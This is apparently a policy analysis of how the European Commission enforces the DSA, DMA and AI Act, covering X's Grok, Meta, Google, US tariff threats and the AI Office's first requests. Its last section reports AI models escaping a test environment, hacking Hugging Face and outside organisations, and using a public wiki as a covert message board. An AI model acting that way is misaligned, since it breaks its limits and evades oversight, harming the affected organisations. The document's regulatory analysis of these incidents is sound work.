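Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the DSA and found that none of them mentions Grok as a possible risk. Vergnolle also found that the DSA covers all three variants of Grok that X offers, because each is either part of X's service or a "related system". X might object that Grok is a separate product from a separate company, an argument Vergnolle considered. If that objection were right, any platform could shrink its duties by leaving its riskiest features to an affiliate. The full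 study has not yet appeared, so outsiders can't check the legal argument in detail.

The reports were also weak on the general risk. X treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and limiting what minors could see. It called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area", yet classed its spread as a low risk because it believed its controls were working. This was a poor guide to the risk on a platform with a tool that can generate pictures on request, though it may have been defensible for one where people upload them.

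The Commission asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025, well before it opened its investigation, including about antisemitic content the chatbot had produced that summer, according to a Commission statement reprinted by IT-Online. X still did not put effective safeguards in place before the scandal. This is only one case, but it counts against Christoph's impression that platforms take their duties more seriously once the Commission starts asking questions.

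### Ten months without a decision

As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not issued preliminary findings or a decision on Grok by early December 2026. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, still treated the outcome as open.

It is less clear whether the Commission has taken emergency action over Grok. The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* noted that the Commission can impose interim measures during an investigation if a company's own fixes fall short. In July, Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) linked to an earlier story with a headline about a "mesure conservatoire", or protective measure, against X over Grok. The French term can mean an order to preserve documents or an order to change a service, so the headline doesn't establish that the Commission ordered changes to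 Grok.

Ten months is not unusual for a DSA case. The Commission took nine months to reach preliminary findings against Temu and about fifteen in the case about TikTok's ad archive. If the Grok case moved at the same pace as Temu's, a decision would come in late August 2027.

But the normal pace is slow for AI. Users made more than a million images with Grok in nine days, and by August 2027 xAI may have replaced the version they used several times. A fine could still deter other developers, but it would come too late to affect many of their decisions about releasing models.

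Developers can also learn about the Commission from how long the case takes. Testing hundreds of products takes time, but the Commission should already know whether X sent it a report before deploying Grok. If even that question takes a year and a half, developers may suspect that something other than a lack of evidence is delaying the Commission. The delay could be legitimate, since officials also have to decide whether Grok counts as part of X, and X has already shown that it will fight procedural mistakes in court. It could also be that the Commission fears American retaliation. Part of the case is also much older. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains that the Commission extended proceedings opened in December 2023 to cover X's announced switch to recommendations based on Grok. Those proceedings had already been running for 25 months.

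xAI also develops frontier models. By signing the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it promised the AI Office careful risk assessments of the same family of models that X left out of its DSA reports. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while by an outside estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users late that year. If X escapes a penalty, xAI will have little reason to expect one for a thin assessment under the AI Act.

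The EU now has other laws it can use, including the AI Act's model rules and a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The ban is easier to enforce in one respect, because officials can prove that a tool undresses people without judging the quality of a risk report. But it doesn't cover new, unforeseen uses of chatbots, which only a good risk assessment could catch.

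### Four years of reports on scam advertisements

On the day Vergnolle's article appeared, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that users in the EU saw millions of these ads billions of times. A typical ad uses AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that a public figure has made money from an investment. People who click on it reach a fraudulent page that asks for their payment details.

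The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess how severe and likely this risk was, or look closely enough at tactics that scammers use repeatedly. It also thinks Meta's safeguards were weak, partly because Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically, and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

Part of the evidence comes from Meta's own annual reports, which identified the risk of scam ads. That risk remained largely unchanged over the first four reports, and the Commission treats this as a sign that Meta did not learn from experience. Comparing reports is useful because it needs no test purchases. If a company reports the same danger at about the same level every year, either its safeguards don't work or it isn't measuring their effects. AI developers release new models more than once a year, so the AI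 Office could soon compare their successive assessments in the same way.

A risk can also stay the same because scammers improve as fast as the defences, and Meta may well argue this in its reply. The findings are preliminary, and Meta has not yet had the chance to answer them formally. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose a fine that takes into account how long the breach lasted and whether it recurred.

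The Commission was also slow. It opened these proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, by which time Meta had filed four reports. If the Commission had objected after the first or second, many people might have been spared their losses. For AI developers, the case suggests that a poor report can go unchallenged for years, but that the Commission may eventually read all of a company's reports together.

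### Proving that an assessment is bad

Two of the three defects in Temu's assessment were in its method. Officials could find them by reading the assessment and comparing it with the service, without showing that anyone had been hurt. An AI developer could make the same mistakes by citing research on language models in general without testing its own model, or by testing the model without the tools that let it browse the web and run code. The AI Office could object to either mistake as the Commission did to Temu's.

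Temu's underestimate of illegal goods was harder to prove, and the method that worked there, test purchases, would often fail with frontier models. Unsafe chargers are common enough to turn up in a small number of purchases, whereas the worst harms from AI are rare or have never happened. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its model will help to cause a disaster at 1 in 10,000, when the true figure is 1 in 100. There is still a 99% chance that no such disaster will happen in the first year, so a regulator who waited for evidence of harm would almost always find nothing to contradict the developer's estimate.

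The AI Office would have to test the steps that lead to a disaster instead. Its experts could check whether a model can break into a well-defended network, or how long its safeguards hold out against people trying to get round them. If a developer reported that its model couldn't do something and the experts got it to do so in an afternoon, that would be as good evidence as a failed charger. The Office would have more trouble if both sides agreed on the test results but disagreed about the danger, because there is no accepted method for turning a score on a hacking test into the probability of a catastrophe. A developer could find respected scientists to defend a low estimate, and the judges in Luxembourg might hesitate to call its work careless.

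The Commission has not yet fined a company for badly assessing a risk that had not yet caused harm. By the time it acted against Temu, X and Meta, users were already seeing the illegal goods, altered photographs and scam ads. No court has decided how good an assessment must be to count as diligent, though Temu's appeal may settle part of that question. If the judges ruled that an honest effort is enough, AI developers would cite the ruling, but the AI Act explicitly requires testing, which would still give the AI Office something firmer to rely on.

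A decision that X broke the law by adding Grok without a prior report would come closest to filling the gap. The duty arose on the day X switched the chatbot on, before the harm occurred, so the Commission could find a breach without proving how many images followed.

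## Google's 2026 fine and the threat of American tariffs

The Commission had little reason to expect American retaliation when it fined Temu, whose owner is Chinese. Google was a riskier target. When the Commission fined it €890 million on 23 July 2026, American officials had been warning for almost a year that penalties on US technology companies could seriously harm Europe's trade. President Trump announced a trade investigation the next day.

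### Two breaches and 28 months

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two decisions. The larger fine, €460 million, was for favouring Google's own services in search results. The Act bars gatekeepers from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. The Commission found that Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions, or made them stand out with images and filters that competitors did not get.

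The other fine, €430 million, was over Google Play, Google's app store. Like Apple, Google restricted developers from steering customers elsewhere. The fees it charged developers who did so were also higher, and lasted longer, than the Commission thought the law allowed.

The Commission opened both investigations on 25 March 2024, the same day as the cases that led to Apple's and Meta's fines. It sent Google preliminary findings on 19 March 2025 and took another 16 months to decide. The Google cases lasted almost 28 months, compared with 13 months for Apple's and Meta's.

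The Commission has explained this delay only in general terms. It cited a thorough investigation, feedback from other companies, Google's detailed written replies and "extensive dialogue" with Google. During that dialogue, Google changed its terms for app developers and began testing new layouts for search results, which officials then had to assess. But Apple and Meta had also changed their terms before their decisions, and the Commission finished those cases in half the time. Search may be harder to judge, because a layout that helps hotels can hurt booking sites, and no arrangement is obviously neutral. That doesn't explain the delay over Google Play, where the Commission had already worked through similar questions with Apple.

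The fines were small for a company of Google's size. Together they came to about $1 billion, slightly less than one day's revenue for its parent, Alphabet, which took in about $400 billion in 2025. The maximum for a single first breach would have been about forty times as much. If the Commission fined an AI developer with a turnover of €10 billion the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum, it would pay €7.5 million.

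Google has paid much more under ordinary competition law. Three weeks before the DMA decisions, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over Google's conditions for phone makers (*Google Android*, 2026). That fine covered about seven and a half years of conduct, which works out to some €550 million a year. If the DMA breaches lasted from March 2024 until the decisions, the new fines come to about €375 million a year, even though Alphabet's revenue has roughly tripled since the Android decision in 2018.

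### Google's response

The Commission ordered Google to treat other companies' services fairly in its search results and to let app developers promote offers and make sales outside Google Play. Google had 60 days, until 21 September, to comply or risk periodic penalty payments.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company would have to remove live hotel, flight and restaurant information from search and dismantle safety protections on Google Play. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) quotes him calling the result "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants". Google has an obvious interest in presenting compliance as harmful, though some users may well miss those features. The Commission ordered equal treatment, not the removal of prices, and Google could also comply by displaying competitors' information just as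 prominently.

When it announced the fine, the Commission also called Google's tests for shopping, hotel and flight results "substantial progress towards compliance" and its new steering terms "good progress". It was still assessing other changes and discussing how the decision should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the parts of Google Search that answer questions with generated text.

Google was fined despite its concessions, whereas TikTok avoided a fine by making promises about its ad archive. Google's fine slightly weakens the lesson other firms might have drawn from TikTok's case, that a company can always wait for the Commission's objections and then settle without a fine.

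The deadline has now passed, but it is unclear whether the Commission thinks Google complies or whether Google has appealed against the fines. Google said on the day of the decisions that it was evaluating an appeal, according to PPC Land (2026). Companies have a little over two months to file one, so the appeal deadline falls in early October.

Google did appeal against two other DMA orders from July. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reported on 29 September that the company was contesting its duties to share search data with competitors and to open Android to other firms' AI services, citing privacy. The earlier Android fine took eight years to reach a final judgment, and at that pace a challenge to the 2026 fines would end in 2034.

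### A year of pressure

Trade policy had already affected the timing of one Google decision. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine the company under ordinary competition law for favouring its own tools for buying and selling online ads. According to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, blocked an announcement planned for 1 September because he feared that the United States would not carry out a promised cut in tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine four days later. Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301 (Fortnam 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs and other measures against foreign practices that the American government judges unfair to US commerce.

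That November, Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked lower duties on European steel and aluminium, then at 50%, to softer enforcement of the EU's digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, rejected the offer the same day, saying "The European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025).

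The Commission fined X on 5 December. Later that month the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), led by Jamieson Greer, threatened European companies by name. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI among those the USTR said had long enjoyed free access to the American market. The USTR warned of fees or restrictions on foreign services. Because Mistral was named, a dispute about app stores and social networks could hurt a European AI company that had no part in it.

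Washington also put pressure on individuals. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would deny visas to foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. On 23 December, the State Department used this policy against Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four people from European organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. None was a serving Commission official, and the complaint was about speech, not competition. Still, officials who work on a case against an American platform now have to consider that they may be denied a US visa, even years after leaving the job.

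In the spring the United States and the EU began talks about the DMA. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer as saying in April that they were happening "really for the first time ever". The Korea Times (2026) reported that Greer told Congress that month he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital regulation. Euronews (2026) quoted Šefčovič as saying, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk."

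That promise covered only the text of the DMA. The Commission can leave the text unchanged and still decide which companies to investigate, how long to take and how much to fine. For a firm judging how credible the law is, those choices are better evidence than declarations that the rulebook is safe.

Meanwhile the EU was approving the tariff agreement it had reached with Trump at Turnberry, Scotland, in 2025. The European Parliament passed it by 440 votes to 151 in June. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) noted that the vote left open whether the DMA and DSA would survive American pressure. The member states gave final approval on 25 June (*EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, EUbusiness, 2026). On 21 July, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking for action against the EU's technology rules, including trade investigations (*US lawmakers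 urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, Foo, 2026). The Commission fined Google two days later.

### The investigation Trump announced

Within hours, Trade Representative Greer called the fine part of an "increasingly aggressive approach" to American companies in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He said of the DMA talks that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The next day Trump wrote that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation", according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*. Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission said it would engage with Washington to de-escalate.

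A president's announcement does not itself start an investigation. The USTR normally has to publish a notice, define what it is investigating, seek consultations with the foreign government, invite comments and often hold hearings. It can then decide whether the practice is unfair and which products or services to target. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) noted that these formal steps were still pending on 27 July. It is unclear whether the USTR has taken them since, and there is no clear public record of a tariff imposed specifically over the Google fine.

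The picture is confusing because Washington has used Section 301 against the EU for other reasons at the same time.

| Complaint | Steps taken by early December 2026 | Link to Google's fine |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | Tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies from 24 July | In preparation before the fine |
| Excess manufacturing capacity | Opened in March, upheld in November, 15% tariff on EU goods proposed | Opened four months before the fine |
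| Fines on US technology companies | Announced by Trump on 24 July, formal opening unclear | Direct response to the fine |

The forced-labour tariffs replaced global tariffs that were about to expire, according to the Chinese business report *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). They were not retaliation over Google, although they took effect on the day Trump threatened the EU over the company. The manufacturing case covers the EU, China, Japan and a dozen or so other economies. Comments on it are due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Gaveas (2026) reported in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* that the Commission rejected the charge of overproduction and told Washington to respect the 15% ceiling in their trade agreement.

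The manufacturing case also suggests how long a digital one might take, since the USTR reached a finding about eight months after opening the manufacturing case. If it had opened the digital case on the day of Trump's announcement and worked at the same speed, it would reach a finding in late March 2027. So the lack of a digital tariff by December doesn't mean that the threat was empty.

In October the campaigner Penfrat (2026) posted an extract from a Politico report based on two anonymous sources. It said that the United States had again warned that it would not lower tariffs on steel and various other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, and that the Commission had passed this message on to member states. Their trade ministers reviewed relations with the United States on 30 November, and Greer joined them by video, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs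 Council (Trade)* (2026). As far as the public record shows, the Commission has not withdrawn or reduced Google's fines.

### The complaint of discrimination

The American government calls the digital rules discriminatory, and the numbers partly support this. US firms account for six of the seven gatekeepers and 23 of the 24 services under the DMA, according to *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), by the industry association CCIA. The seventh gatekeeper is TikTok's Chinese owner. Booking counts as American because of its parent company, although it runs its website from Amsterdam. The first three companies to receive DMA fines, Apple, Meta and Google, are all American.

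In the report that quoted Greer, Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) argue that the DMA is a discriminatory and "extractive" regime aimed at America's largest technology companies, and that this gives the United States a strong case under Section 301. But they prefer a negotiated solution and treat Section 301 as a last resort. After the Google fine, ITIF (2026) welcomed Trump's announcement and said the EU had ignored repeated warnings.

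The Commission says its rules apply fairly to "all companies that operate in the EU", according to CEPA, an American think tank. Formally this is right, since the DMA's thresholds are based on turnover, market value and users, not nationality. But neutral thresholds can still affect mostly companies from one country, and the people who wrote the DMA could easily have worked out which companies would meet them. The uneven effect might also just reflect the market, since American firms built most of the world's largest platforms and any law about such platforms will mostly apply to them. The best test would be whether the Commission spares comparable European companies, but there are hardly any.

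The charge that the EU uses fines to raise money is weaker. Greer pointed out that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of its budget, which is more than many member states contribute. But the Commission could have fined Google tens of billions of euros in 2026, and it chose a fine of less than €1 billion. Income from fines also reduces what member states pay into the budget, so the officials who impose them don't get to spend more.

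CCIA's procedural complaint, that DMA cases put the burden of proof on companies, deserves more attention. When the limits of a duty are also unclear, as with the fees for steering, officials have wide freedom to choose whom to pursue. An official could use that freedom against American firms without leaving any proof, and an innocent official would have trouble disproving the accusation. The Commission could make the suspicion less plausible by promptly publishing its full reasoning, which it failed to do in X's case.

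The charge of discrimination would probably follow the Commission into AI as soon as it fined an American developer and not Mistral.

### Did the Commission defy the threat?

A fine is better evidence of a regulator's resolve when it risks retaliation, and the Commission had good reason to expect some. It had seen a threat of Section 301 action after the ad-technology fine and another in December, and the letter from Congress was two days old. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890 million fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) also noted the tariff threat in its headline. The Commission issued the fine in the week Washington was replacing its tariffs, which suggests that officials did not choose the date to avoid a confrontation.

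European companies sell roughly €500 billion of goods in the United States each year. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all of those goods would come to about €5 billion a year, more than five times Google's fine, though American buyers would bear part of it. In Europe, the tariff would mostly hurt exporters with no connection to Google. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom 冯 interviewed, considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301, because it starts a second dispute over trade instead of addressing the original one directly. Carmakers and steel companies then have a reason to ask their governments why they should face tariffs for the benefit of hotel-booking sites.

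The Commission has continued to act against American companies since then. It designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August and issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements in December. Washington renewed its warning in October, which also suggests that it had not got what it wanted, although negotiators sometimes repeat a demand after winning part of it.

However, the Commission may have adjusted the fine in response to the tariff threat long before announcing it. The decisions came 28 months after the cases opened and four weeks after the EU had finally approved the tariff agreement. The penalties were small, and the Commission praised Google's progress when it announced them. Given the reported argument over the ad-technology fine, nobody can rule out that trade officials influence such decisions.

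None of these facts is conclusive. The Commission's victory in the Android case on 2 July could explain the timing just as well as the trade agreement, since a regulator would prefer to fine Google soon after beating it in court. The Commission may also have kept the fines low because the law was new and Google was already changing its conduct. In the ad-technology case, the reported objection delayed the fine by only four days, and the fine was still large, at €2.95 billion.

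The Commission could also be firm about whether to fine a company but flexible about everything else. Suppose a gatekeeper would face a 70% chance of a €3 billion fine without American pressure, and a 70% chance of a €900 million fine with it. The pressure would cut the expected penalty from €2.1 billion to €630 million, and by more if the case also took a year longer. Someone who only counted fines would see no change, even though most of the deterrent had gone.

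How much firms should learn from the Google fine therefore depends on whether a weak regulator would have imposed it too. Few weak regulators would have risked a multibillion-euro fine in early 2026, while the steel offer was still open. A late fine equal to a day's revenue was probably less risky, though the uproar it caused shows that even a small fine carried some risk.

On this evidence, Washington could not stop the Commission from fining Google, and firms would be unwise to count on the United States to block enforcement. They have much less reason to believe that the tariff threat had no effect on the date or amount of the fine.

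American threats also have a credibility problem. Trump threatened a Section 301 case over the ad-technology fine in September 2025, and the USTR was preparing one in December, yet in July 2026 the President was still announcing that an investigation would begin. The Commission has good reason to take the next warning less seriously if the United States keeps threatening without acting. If the United States imposes a tariff explicitly tied to the DMA in 2027, the next fine on an American company will be harder to impose, but it will also be stronger evidence that the Commission is willing to enforce its rules.

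### Evidence that could settle the question

Internal Commission documents would help most in judging whether American pressure delayed the Google decision. If they showed that the officials on the case were ready to decide in autumn 2025 and that commissioners held it back for the trade agreement, the pressure worked. If the officials were still testing Google's new search layouts in June 2026, it probably didn't. The full decisions should also show how the Commission arrived at fines of €460 million and €430 million, and whether it reduced them for a reason that would apply to any company.

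Google's case can already be compared with those of companies that Washington does not protect, but only roughly. Temu's case took 19 months, nine fewer than Google's, and its fine was about a fifteenth of the legal maximum, compared with a fortieth for Google. These differences are consistent with gentler treatment of American companies, but the two fines fall under different laws, and dangerous baby toys may deserve a harsher penalty than a badly placed hotel link. Apple and Meta, both American, were also fined faster than Temu. A DMA case against ByteDance would be a better comparison, because it would involve the same law and officials as Google's without the threat of American tariffs.

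Firms can also watch for the "ceasefire" that Greer asked for, which the Commission could grant without announcing it. It could open no new DMA investigations of American companies for a year, or let Google miss its September deadline without a daily penalty, and describe either as constructive dialogue. In a single case, a ceasefire is hard to distinguish from ordinary slowness, as Apple's 14 months of negotiation showed. It would be easier to recognise if decisions against several American companies stalled together and resumed soon after a trade agreement.

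## The first months of enforcing the EU's frontier AI rules

The cases against Google, X and Temu are indirect evidence of how the Commission will treat AI developers, but there is now some direct evidence too. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act's model rules in August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that got into other organisations' systems. By early December it had not fined a developer, ordered changes to a model or opened formal proceedings under these rules.

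### The powers, article by article

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information from a developer, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. Its other powers depend heavily on this one because officials start out knowing much less about a model than the company that built it.

Article 92 lets the Office examine the model itself. According to Christoph, it may do so if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, raises an alert about a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

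Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, either measure would mean cutting off European users. Losing them could hurt the company more than a fine. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €300 million, about as much revenue as it would lose in six weeks off the European market.

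Article 101 allows fines on developers for a poor risk assessment, but also for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 1%, but the 3% maximum applies to these breaches too.

Before demanding access or ordering measures, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which can end in binding commitments. A separate regulation sets the procedures for testing models and imposing fines, including how the Office selects experts and how a company can answer preliminary findings. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

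### A year of duties without penalties

Developers have had to follow the model rules since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It had announced it would spend that year working closely with developers, particularly those that followed the Code of Practice, according to EUbusiness. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of receiving information and discussing with companies how they handled systemic risks. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

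This period was not a retreat by the Commission, because its end date was known in advance. But it left officials dependent on companies' goodwill, including when they wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same. The EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

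The approaching deadline may have helped. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. In June, Virkkunen pointed out that companies would soon have to comply with requests for information and access, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. But Anthropic might have agreed anyway, and OpenAI had cooperated without being forced to. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing newer models from both companies, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

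### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's duties and show its compliance in some other way.

Signing the Code mainly affects how closely the Commission checks a company. Christoph reports that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. The Commission must also consider promises made under the Code when it sets a fine.

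Refusing to sign therefore means some extra paperwork for a company. This may not bother Meta, which has plenty of lawyers and avoids making promises that officials could later quote against it. Companies would have a stronger incentive to sign if the Commission visibly treated signatories and non-signatories differently, as Christoph recommended before enforcement began.

Signing the Code is also weak evidence of good conduct, since xAI promised careful risk assessments under it while X left Grok out of its DSA reports. Signing doesn't protect a company from formal questions either. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code and still received them in the autumn.

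### Who received the first requests

News reports disagree about when the first requests for information went out and who received them. The most exact date, 24 August, comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Articles that give 1 September are using the day the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

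| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers began |
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests |
| 26 August | Virkkunen disclosed them in an interview |
| 1 September | The Commission confirmed them at a briefing |
| 9 October | Virkkunen described their topics to the Scientific Panel; the press reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
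| Late November | The press reported further questions to both companies |
| Early December | The Commission was still assessing their replies |

It is unclear how many companies received requests. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported requests to over 30 companies. But in an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen links that figure to copyright questions, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

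Officials sent the copyright questions to companies that had not answered informal ones, whether or not those companies had signed the Code. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it rewards companies for answering informal questions. It could also reward a company that talks to the Office constantly but changes little.

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Euractiv describes a similar process for these letters, in which the Commission can send a second request to a developer that does not reply, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores that one. The letters were therefore about the mildest formal step available. Mätzler nevertheless thinks they are less simple than their title suggests, and reads them as a sign that the Office expects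 developers to have used the first year to prepare.

The Commission's questions about safety were well chosen. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the three topics were security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

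Officials can check many of the answers without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. For example, they can ask an outside evaluator how many days it had to test a model, or compare a developer's account of its monitoring with its logs. If a company has exaggerated, the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply without arguing over whether its risk assessment was good enough.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

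In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

The Commission first responded by holding talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. These were under way by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' reporting. A news agency report, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), had already mentioned the requests on 9 October.

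In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials asked how many incidents there had been, which parts of the EU they had affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This last question goes beyond the two incidents and suggests that officials are following the technical research as well as the news.

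The Commission is not formally investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described it as investigating them. A spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings in December or January.

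A third incident may raise a simpler legal question, which is whether OpenAI reported it on time. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission said two days later that it had received an incident report from the company, but Regnier would not say when. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before the public did. If the incident was serious enough to require a report, the Commission could judge any delay from a few dates and documents, which would be much easier than showing that a risk assessment was careless. The report may have arrived promptly, but nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can check.

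### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Commission's case over the hacking incidents may fail even if the Commission is determined to win it. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them, according to Constantin.

Virkkunen disagrees, and called the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources expect the argument to be that a company may have failed to assess its risks properly even if the failure occurred during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Developers must also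 address the risk of losing control of a model, and a duty to prevent this would miss some of the most dangerous moments if it began only at release.

The companies could reply that Article 2 decides whether the Act applies at all, so Article 55 cannot cover what Article 2 excludes. On this reading, "development" in Article 55 would mean the development of models that the company has since put on the market. A developer would then have to account for risks from training a released model, but not from testing one that it might never release.

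The Act applies to testing "in real-world conditions", and the Commission could say that a test met that description once the model reached actual organisations' systems. The Act's definition of real-world testing weakens this argument, because it refers to the trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these models to break into Hugging Face.

Much may depend on the release dates. The exclusion covers only work done before release, so it does not help a company that was testing a model it already sold in Europe. Officials would therefore need to know which versions were involved and whether Europeans could already use them. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

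The dates of the incidents are also a problem, because both became public before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The companies were already subject to the duties, so the Commission can argue that it is using a new power to enforce an existing obligation. A court might still object to a fine for conduct that ended before the power began. A fine would be easier to defend if it were based on what the companies did after 2 August, such as leaving a poor risk assessment unchanged or answering the Commission's questions badly.

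If the judges read the exclusion broadly, companies could test a dangerous model internally and the AI Office could not act until they released it. Some might delay release and use the model for their own work. Firms would ignore the Office at that stage, however determined they thought it was, because it would have no authority over them. The Office could still ask about released models, and legislators could close the gap, though at their usual pace this would take years.

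A cautious Commission might avoid the question by first bringing a case that would be easier to win, such as one about late reporting or misleading answers. But if it never tests the limits of the exclusion, developers can safely assume that the broad view is right.

### Four months without a decision

There is no public sign that the AI Office has used its power to evaluate a model under Article 92. The testing by the EU's cybersecurity agency seems to rest on access that the companies granted, not on a formal demand. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that help build better ones. The panel could trigger an evaluation by raising an alert, but the Commission has not announced one.

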